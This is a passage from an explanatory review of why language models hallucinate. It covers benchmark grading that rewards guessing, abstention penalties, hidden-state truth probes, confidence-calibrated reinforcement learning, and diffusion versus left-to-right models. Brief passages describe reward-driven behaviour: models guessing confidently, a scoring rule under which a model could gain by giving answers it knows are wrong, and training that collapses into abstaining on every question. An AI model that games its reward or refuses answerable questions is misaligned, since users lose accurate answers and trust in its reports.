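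Developers don't rely on scale alone, which is the larger difficulty for Coveney and Succi's argument. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% to GPT-6 Astra's 51% by scaling would have required about 130,000 times as much computation, which is not credible for one generation of models. Something else must have changed, most likely in training. Still, the error rates on all the factual tests are far higher than a laboratory would accept from an instrument. About one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers on AA-Omniscience is wrong, and Google's overviews were wrong on about one in 11 SimpleQA questions even with web access.

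## Can rewarding "I don't know" reduce hallucination without a larger or different model?

A developer can cut false answers by getting a model to abstain more often, without enlarging it or changing the order in which it writes. Kalai and colleagues think developers have had little reason to do this, because most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", and a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, and even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

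Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, and nine work this way. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a plausible invention may still score higher than "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, which was not in their sample, subtracts points for wrong answers. In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests make little difference while hundreds of others reward guessing.

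This shows what the tests reward, but not how much those rewards influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than the older o4-mini. Presumably either its much lower error rate mattered to the company or other improvements outweighed the drop in accuracy.

### How sure should a model be before it answers?

If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention earns zero, answering earns on average

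p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then gains on average by answering when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

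No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, so any penalty above zero fits it. At a penalty of 0.1, a model could follow the guidance and still guess whenever it was 10% sure. An open rubric removes this ambiguity by stating the penalty in the question.

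### What happens when the question states the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether each kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They put all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used a simple consistency check as the method. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". An invented date is likely to change between attempts, but the check will miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

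The table shows the results on the ordinary questions, with no scoring rule in the prompt. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
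| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, so every model's accuracy fell. This is the loss of coverage that critics of abstention have in mind. How much it matters depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio, losing 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones it avoided, so a penalty of slightly more than half a point per error would have made the check worthwhile for all four models. The check would have moved all of them down a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

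Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. Each prompt expressed the penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining, but the scores below are in points per 100 questions on the scale where abstaining earns zero.

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with the check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
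| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, and the gain of one or two points there came from having a second attempt. The method also runs the model three times per question, so part of its benefit comes from more computation at answering time, though the network stays the same.

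The instruction alone changed the models' behavior. With a one-point penalty, stating the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18, Grok 4's from 2 to 22 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14. For Grok 4 and Opus 4.5, this helped about as much as running the check without stating the rule. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points from the instruction.

At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. The score alone does not distinguish between two possible explanations. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, which would be poor calibration, or they may have estimated them well but failed to apply the rule, which would be a failure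 of control.

The same instructions reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two small models. When the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary questions therefore came from caution, not from knowing less. Its caution was mostly justified, because only roughly 9% of its extra answers were right. Its abstentions fell by 61.7 points between the two prompts, while its right answers rose by 5.8 points.

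Claude Opus 4.5 lost more correct answers by abstaining. It had abstained on about a third of the ordinary questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. If it answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, it got about a quarter of them right. Those extra answers would be useful to someone playing a quiz but probably not to someone checking a drug dose.

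### Does a model know when it is wrong?

A model can apply a threshold only if something inside it tracks how likely its answer is to be right. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for this information in hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it reads. They gave models prewritten true and false texts from three datasets, one about common misconceptions and two of dialogues. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the hidden states, to tell true texts from false ones. The probe's score is the probability that it rates a random false text as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

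On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a probe on the best layer averaged 0.952. Most of the signal was in the difference between the average hidden state for true texts and the average for false ones. When Lee and colleagues removed this difference, the score fell to 0.499. Asking the models directly whether a text was true scored only 0.660. The probes had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples, so the gap doesn't prove that the models already had information missing from their answers, but it suggests that their answers could make better use of the information they have.

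Detection also improved with size. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 for models below 2 billion and reached about 0.98 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Hron and colleagues had found that detection got worse with size when they trained detectors on models' own answers, but their score falls when there are fewer false answers to find. Lee and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem, and they gave every model the same texts. Their result suggests that scale helps a model recognise false statements, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

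A model can recognise someone else's false statement more easily than its own, since its own errors are ones it already rated as plausible. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues took the true–false difference they had found in ready-made texts and applied it to 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the score fell to 0.477. This signal did not carry over to the model's own answers, though they may contain another. The difference also pointed in almost unrelated directions in the three datasets, so a developer would probably need new labelled examples for each kind of error.

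Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is more directly related to abstention. It involves features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features leads the model to decline and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress that group, so the model says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

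This could explain some ordinary hallucinations. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. The evidence comes from one model and a few names, but it suggests that a model that abstains by default can still guess when it recognizes a person's name but lacks the fact requested.

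Larger models won't necessarily know their limits better. In their OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it can answer each one. They argue that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A larger network that has learned a little about many more people would face this harder judgement more often.

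### Training a model to state honest confidence

Changing the reward in training is a more direct test of whether grading causes overconfidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model earns a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, as on most benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

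c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its true chance of being right. If p is 0.6, honesty earns 0.36 on average and a claim of certainty earns 0.2.

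A different penalty could have encouraged deliberately wrong answers. Suppose Damani and colleagues had used the logarithm of the stated probability, another common way to score forecasts. A model whose best answer was 10% likely to be right would then lose about 0.23 points on average by giving that answer and reporting 10% confidence. It could avoid the loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The Brier score never makes this worthwhile, because its penalty never exceeds the one point given for a right answer.

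The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The other six tests cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, and include SimpleQA.

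| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error matches the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests, as it would if the model claimed near-certainty about every answer. With the new reward, the same network reached almost the same accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03. This is good evidence that the reward caused the overconfidence, at least at this size. Longer deliberation cannot explain much of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty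 first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 without that analysis.

But the new reward did not reduce hallucination by itself. The model still answered every question, and 38% of its HotpotQA answers were still wrong. If users saw the model's stated confidence, these wrong answers would no longer be confident falsehoods, and a developer could withhold answers below a chosen threshold. How well that would work depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this separation at 0.69 on the scale used for the probe scores, which is better than the ordinarily trained model's 0.50 but far from perfect. A strict threshold would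 therefore discard many right answers too.

The calibration error of 0.21 on the other six tests is also high. On unfamiliar material, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also rewarding confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Training a model to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded abstention itself when training two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", wrong answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, and abstentions reached 41.0%. The model answered the remaining 48.7% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before. The training therefore reduced wrong answers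 by about 22 percentage points, but may also have reduced right answers by up to 19 points.

A 2-billion-parameter model, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up abstaining on every question at the same reward. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones faces the same odds of being right on every question, so a small change in the reward can switch it from always answering to always abstaining. On open-ended questions, the training failed because the models wrote "I don't know" so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward.

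The trade-off was better in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), where researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for expressing uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training. Afterward, it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It would otherwise have got most of these questions wrong, and accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous value.

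*KARL* (2026) explains how training of this kind can collapse. A common method samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a model gives six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average is −0.75, so both abstentions are reinforced, even if the model could have found the right answer with more practice. Early in training, many groups contain no right answer, so the model drifts towards abstaining. Once it abstains in every response to a question, all the responses score the same and learning stops.

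*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) makes a similar argument as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A good scoring rule determines which behavior earns the most reward, but training may never produce that behavior. The paper's remedy resembles Damani and colleagues' method, which has the model always answer and applies the penalty to its stated confidence.

A fixed penalty also trains only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites TruthRL, a method that uses a penalty of one point, and Reinforced Hesitation, for which researchers trained a separate model for each penalty. With fixed penalties, a hospital and a quiz website would need different models. Such training can reduce hallucination without improving control, because the model doesn't learn to adjust when a user states different stakes. The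 paper proposes training on stated confidence targets instead, so one model can work at several thresholds. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the original theory with Kalai and colleagues, has called the same goal "behavioral calibration".

### Long answers and missing knowledge

A threshold is easiest to apply to a question about a single fact. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 36%, so a model that applied a 75% threshold to the whole text would refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the claims would be true. Applying the threshold to each claim and leaving out the doubtful ones would make more sense. But a penalty per false claim also favors short, safe answers, and Chakrabarti's results suggest that a model's uncertainty predicts its first error better than later ones. Kalai and colleagues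 describe their division of answers into right, wrong and abstained as deliberately simple, and would like tests to handle hedged wording such as "I would guess" as well.

They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The developer or the model then has to infer the stakes from the request, and a model that does well when the prompt includes a penalty may misjudge how serious an unstated one is. Tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect.

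The more basic objection is that abstaining removes a false statement without supplying a true one. Someone looking for a person's birthday still doesn't have it after reading "I don't know", though they know to look elsewhere. Vempala said in a talk on the work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, but a model could do this by declining nearly every question.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model with more knowledge would still sometimes need to abstain. Some questions have no available answer, however large the model or however well it searches or reasons, because nobody has published the fact or the question is ambiguous. A model that has learned to always guess will answer those questions too.

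## Do models that do not write left to right hallucinate less?

Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, so they allow a more direct test of LeCun's claim that token-by-token generation causes hallucination. Some open diffusion models roughly match autoregressive models of similar size on general tests, and in 2026 researchers began to compare how often the two kinds hallucinate.

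### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It is a transformer, but each position can use the words after it as well as those before it.

For each training text, the developers draw a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1 and hide each token with probability t. At t = 0.5, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" might become "Marie ___ was ___ in ___". The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and training minimises the average of

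(1/t) × (sum of −log p over the hidden tokens)

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Dividing by t makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low masking ratios. Google trained BERT in a similar way but with a fixed ratio. LLaDA's ratio goes all the way up to 1, so the network also learns to start from a text that consists only of gaps.

LLaDA starts an answer that way, with the prompt followed by a set number of gaps. It predicts all the gaps at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident of and masks the others again. It repeats this with the kept tokens visible until no gaps remain. The user chooses the number of steps. With 1,024 gaps and 1,024 steps, the model keeps one new token per step, and with 128 steps it keeps eight.

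Generating several tokens at once is faster, but the choice of each one can't depend on the others. If a sentence could mention either San Francisco or Los Angeles, the model might produce "San Angeles".

### A different order but the same target

LLaDA's training objective still measures how well the model fits its training text. For example, suppose the model gives a two-word text a probability of 0.4 if it writes the first word first and 0.1 if it writes the second word first. If the order is chosen at random, the text's probability is 0.25, and the negative logarithm of that is 1.39. The training objective instead averages the negative logarithms for the two orders, 0.92 and 2.30, which gives 1.61. This average is never below the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so training lowers an upper limit on the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly.

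A diffusion model therefore also learns to imitate text, so Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors applies to it. If left-to-right writing is the main cause of hallucination, diffusion models should hallucinate less, especially in long answers, where errors can compound most. If imitation is the main cause, they should hallucinate about as much as autoregressive models that fit the text equally well.

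The test is less decisive for LeCun's formula. A standard diffusion model never changes a token after fixing it. If it fixes one token per step, a 1,000-token answer still takes 1,000 irreversible choices, and the chance of getting them all right could shrink in the same way. These models can therefore show the effect of changing the direction of writing, but not the effect of letting a model revise earlier tokens.

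It is also hard to find two models that fit text equally well. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to reach the same likelihood. They doubt that this estimate carries over to practical tasks, partly because diffusion training optimises only a bound on the likelihood.

Their own results support that doubt. The published abstract of *Large Language Diffusion Models* describes LLaDA as comparable to autoregressive models that the researchers built themselves and trained on the same data. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) report that the base version of a successor, iLLaDA, averaged 63.9 on eight general, mathematical and programming tests, against 63.3 for the base version of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. After post-training, Qwen2.5 led by 77.1 to 67.1 on a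 slightly different set of tests, possibly because iLLaDA had no reinforcement learning.

None of those eight tests measures hallucination. The original LLaDA paper does include TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. LLaDA scored 46.4 on it, and Meta's LLaMA 3 scored 44.0. The difference is small, and a model can do well on that test without knowing obscure facts.

### Two matched pairs of base models

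Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, made the first controlled comparison of hallucination in diffusion and left-to-right language models. They paired the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar network and size. They paired a second diffusion model, Dream-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B because Dream's developers had started from Qwen's trained weights. All four were base models. Guo and Tan set the temperature to zero and gave the diffusion models as many steps as there were tokens to write.

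Guo and Tan adapted three tasks from the HalluLens benchmark. In the first, the models answered 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, on well-known and obscure subjects. In the second, they wrote answers of up to 1,024 tokens to 250 open-ended prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into single claims and checked each one against the relevant Wikipedia page. In the third, they were asked about 2,000 invented medicines and living things, whose names Guo and Tan made by recombining real ones. Gemini also judged the answers in the first and third tasks, and its judgments matched human labels 84–91% of the time.

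The share of wrong answers among all questions in the table is what remains after subtracting abstentions and right answers.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answered questions | Unsupported claims in long answers | Invented names accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) | 28.7% | 10.3% | 61% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 21.4% | 3.9% | 75% | 95.1% | 72.9% | 87.1% |
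| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 18.1% | 9.1% | 73% | 89.1% | 62.4% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 27.0% | 6.0% | 67% | 92.5% | 65.5% | 98.5% |

LLaDA abstained less often than LLaMA 3, but it gave fewer right answers and did worse on all four measures of error. Dream was wrong more often than Qwen when it answered, but it abstained more, so it gave fewer wrong answers overall. It also answered a third fewer questions correctly. Some of Dream's apparent abstentions may not have been admissions of ignorance, because Gemini had to label every answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and diffusion models sometimes produce text that is none of these.

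Diffusion models had no advantage in long answers either. Dream's deficit against Qwen was about 3 percentage points both on the short questions it answered and on claims in long answers. LLaDA's deficit was 9 points on short questions and 14 points in long answers. These gaps are only roughly comparable because the two tasks measure different things. But if left-to-right writing were the main source of error in long texts, the diffusion models would probably have narrowed the gap there.

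### What else differs within the pairs

LLaDA's developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained LLaMA 3 on 15 trillion. LLaDA's training data was therefore less than a sixth the size, and many of the facts probably appeared in it less often or not at all. Guo and Tan chose the pair partly because they score about equally on general tests, but a model can match another at school mathematics and still reproduce far fewer obscure facts. The difference in training data could account for much of the gap.

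LLaDA also writes mostly from left to right. Guo and Tan attribute this to its rule of finalizing the most confident predictions first, because the word right after the existing text is usually the easiest to predict. Comparing LLaDA with LLaMA 3 is therefore a weak test of whether writing order affects hallucination.

Dream is a better test because it started with Qwen's knowledge and departs much further from left-to-right order. But its developers trained it on another 580 billion tokens, according to *Dream 7B* (2025). That is only about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen, but further training can overwrite stored facts, particularly when the objective also changes. Guo and Tan acknowledge that the adaptation changes the model's knowledge. They didn't have a version of Qwen trained on the same extra text with next-token prediction, which would have separated the effect of the extra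 training from that of the generation order.

The test conditions may also have been unusually difficult for diffusion models. The models had to fill up to 1,024 gaps as a single block, which their developers had not specifically trained them to do. In practice, developers often have a diffusion model write shorter blocks one after another, from left to right.

An appendix to the study compares the diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini with Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it was converted from. Both are assistants rather than base models. LLaDA2.0-mini has 16 billion parameters and is the small version of the model family that Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. On the short questions, the diffusion version was wrong on 89.9% of those it answered and the autoregressive one on 90.6%. In the long answers, 66.5% of the diffusion version's claims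 were unsupported, against 67.1% for the autoregressive one. Converting this model to diffusion apparently reduced its factual accuracy little or not at all, so the higher error rates of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B may not be typical of diffusion models.

Ling-mini-2.0 treated 80% of the invented names as real, while LLaDA2.0-mini did so for only 39%. But 564 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals began with "As of now, there is no". Its developers probably trained it to use such phrases, so the difference may have little to do with diffusion.

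Post-training distorted the results for the Dream assistant even more. It refused nearly every request or returned almost nothing, so its long answers contained only 23 claims, compared with 13,281 for Qwen's assistant. Of those 23 claims, 95% were supported. Guo and Tan therefore based their main conclusions on base models, though most people use assistants.

### More steps, and text that falls apart

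Guo and Tan also varied the number of steps in the long-answer task from 128 to 1,024. They scored each answer by combining the share of its claims that were supported with the number of supported claims, up to 32. LLaDA scored about 0.27 at every step count. Dream improved each time the steps doubled, but in the main comparison, where it had one step per token, it still reached only 0.340, against Qwen's 0.387.

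They describe Dream's improvement as continuous refinement, but the model cannot revise a token it has already fixed. A simpler explanation is that with more steps, it chooses fewer tokens at the same time. At 128 steps it fixes about eight tokens per step without knowing how they will fit together, and at 1,024 it fixes only about one. If so, the extra computation at answering time removes a problem that autoregressive models do not have.

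Diffusion models also fail in ways that autoregressive models rarely do. Guo and Tan labelled 200 faulty outputs with one or more of three failures:

| Failure | Example | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The model promises to help with a question about a medicine and then stops | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | An answer about a video game ends in a long string of zeros and full stops | 60% | 44% |
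| Context intrusion | After naming a mushroom, the model explains how to find the area of a triangle | 38% | 58% |

These percentages cannot be read as shares of all hallucinations. Guo and Tan describe the sample as "hallucinated outputs" in one place and "broken outputs" in another. If they picked visibly broken outputs, ordinary false statements would be underrepresented. A string of zeros also isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, because nobody would mistake it for a fact. Any such outputs counted as wrong answers exaggerate how often diffusion models mislead people.

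Guo and Tan think context intrusion starts when the model fixes a common token, such as a number, too early and too far ahead, and then has to write text that leads up to it. A milder version appears in Dream's answer about the Teton Range in Wyoming. After 16 of 1,024 steps, the model had written the start of the sentence and the word "Park", with a gap between them. It later filled the gap by placing the mountains in both Yellowstone and Grand Teton National Parks, although the range lies south of Yellowstone. The early "Park" committed the model to naming a park, but did not force this error. An early mistake can thus lead a diffusion model to write wrong words both before and after it in the text.

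### Describing photographs

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compares models that answer questions about images. The researchers asked each model to describe 500 photographs whose objects people had already labelled, then counted the objects it mentioned that were not there. This kind of hallucination contradicts the model's input, so differences in what the models know should matter less than in a quiz.

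| Model | Kind | Absent objects, of objects named | Descriptions with an absent object | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL | Diffusion | 11.7% | 23.2% | 76 |
| InternVL2.5 | Autoregressive | 12.6% | 28.0% | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Autoregressive | 14.0% | 30.4% | 98 |
| LLaVA-Next | Autoregressive | 14.5% | 30.1% | 99 |
| LLaDA-V | Diffusion | 15.6% | 30.7% | 108 |
| Dimple | Diffusion | 19.6% | 34.5% | 99 |
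| MMaDA | Diffusion | 19.8% | 39.4% | 64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Autoregressive | 26.6% | 57.5% | 87 |

Dream-VL named the smallest share of absent objects, so diffusion does not rule out a low hallucination rate. However, its lead over InternVL2.5 is small, and with 500 descriptions, chance alone can move the percentages in the fourth column by about 4 points either way. Dream-VL also wrote shorter descriptions, which may have helped by leaving fewer chances for error. Brevity is not enough on its own, since MMaDA's descriptions were even shorter and contained many more errors.

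Dimple allows a closer comparison because it was trained on the same data as LLaVA-Next. It named more objects that were not in the image, 19.6% against 14.5% for LLaVA-Next. The two models may still differ in other ways, such as the network that processes the image.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas then ran the most direct test of writing order. They made Dimple and LaViDa-LLaDA (an image model built on LLaDA) write strictly from left to right, one token at a time, without changing their weights. If left-to-right writing caused hallucination, the models should have hallucinated more.

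| Model and order | Absent objects, of objects named | Descriptions with an absent object | Descriptions with a language error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple, diffusion order | 19.6% | 34.5% | 13.8% |
| Dimple, left to right | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, diffusion order | 18.4% | 30.9% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, left to right | 17.5% | 30.2% | 1.2% |

LaViDa-LLaDA and Dimple both got slightly better when they wrote left to right. Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the order of writing affects fluency but has little effect on hallucination. That fits LaViDa-LLaDA, whose improvement is small enough to be chance. But writing left to right closed about two-thirds of Dimple's gap with LLaVA-Next. This may be because Dimple's developers trained it autoregressively before switching to diffusion, which gave it practice at writing in that order. The results don't support the idea that writing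 left to right makes models hallucinate more.

Halving the number of steps from 128 to 64 had a similarly uneven effect. The share of LaViDa-LLaDA's descriptions with a language error rose from 3.0% to 87.6%, while the share of named objects that were not in the picture rose only from 18.4% to 18.9%. Choosing several words at once apparently damages the grammar long before it changes which objects the model names.

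### The false words tend to come last

Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that when two diffusion models described images, absent objects tended to appear late in the 128-step process, on average 22 to 26 steps after real ones. In the last three steps of describing a living room, one model added a clock and a vase that were not there. If hallucinations in diffusion models came mainly from early mistakes that later words had to fit, one might expect false words to appear throughout the process.

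*TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured text models' uncertainty about each token at the moment they fixed it in place. Uncertainty was similar for right and wrong answers for most of the process, but near the end it was noticeably higher for wrong answers.

This pattern follows partly from the procedure, because a model that fixes its most confident choices first leaves the doubtful ones until last, when the rest of the sentence is already in place. If the model has written "She was born on ___ in Leeds", it can no longer abstain without leaving the sentence unfinished. An autoregressive model faces a similar problem once it has written "She was born on", but the diffusion model has also written what comes afterwards. That may make it harder for a diffusion model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, though neither study tested this.

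The process can also change a provisional answer before it becomes final. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of wrong provisional answers that became right, right ones that became wrong, and early errors that stayed. In a multiple-choice test by Atabuzzaman and Thomas, the first provisional answer was usually also the final one. They made the correct option shorter than the others, and LaViDa-LLaDA, which is strongly biased toward long options, chose it only 6.4% of the time. Its choice after the first of eight steps matched its final answer in 97.3% of cases.

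### Facts learned in one direction

Diffusion models do have an advantage on the reversal curse, in which autoregressive models fail to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned. Suppose every sentence about an obscure composer has the form "The opera's composer was Ana Brandt". A model trained to predict the next token practises producing the composer's name from the opera, but never the opera from the name. If asked what Ana Brandt composed, it may abstain or invent a title, even though the fact was in its training data.

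Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or previous one. The figures are from their February 2025 preprint.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B assistant | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA-8B assistant | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

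LLaDA did almost equally well in both directions, but mostly because it was much worse than Qwen at producing the next line. Its 4.4-point lead over Qwen at producing the previous line could be due to chance, given only 496 pairs. Its similar performance in both directions is much harder to attribute to chance.

The cause is how the model is trained rather than the order in which it writes. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a model can answer in reverse only if it was explicitly trained to predict the item it has to produce. Random masking provides this training because it sometimes hides the opera and sometimes the composer. Adding similar masking exercises to the training of an otherwise ordinary autoregressive network also reduces the reversal curse.

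It is less clear whether a masked model stores the two directions of a fact as one entry or two. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that the models store each direction separately. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that the directions share some storage, so training on one also helps with the other. Both could be partly right, since separate entries can still share some storage.

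The reversal curse is a drawback of next-token training, but its effect on hallucination is limited. It applies when the training text mentions a fact in only one order and a question requires the other. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 made up a birthday for Kalai, because the question gave the name and requested the date, which is the usual order. A masked model whose training text didn't include the date couldn't supply it in either direction.

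### Models that can change what they have written

Guo and Tan blame their results partly on the diffusion models being unable to correct a token once they had committed to it. Several groups have since worked on this by letting a model mask a doubtful word again or replace it directly. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) added token editing to the LLaDA family in *LLaDA2.1*, mainly to speed up generation, which it can do because a model that can repair its mistakes can risk committing to more words at once.

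Editing would affect LeCun's argument more than diffusion alone would. In Miranda's version of the formula, an answer that goes off track gets back on track with some probability r at each step, and a model that can edit its text has a way to raise r. It could replace "San Angeles" once both words were written, or remove Yellowstone after writing the rest of the paragraph about Grand Teton.

However, a model can only correct errors it recognises. It can spot an impossible city name more easily than a false birthday, which looks just like a true one. Editing should therefore help most with broken or inconsistent text and least with isolated facts that the model never learned. Guo and Tan left testing LLaDA2.1 and the other editing methods for future work. They tested only open models, not commercial ones such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion or Inception Labs' Mercury. Their results therefore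 apply to diffusion models that cannot edit, and may not hold for newer designs.

### LeCun's own alternatives

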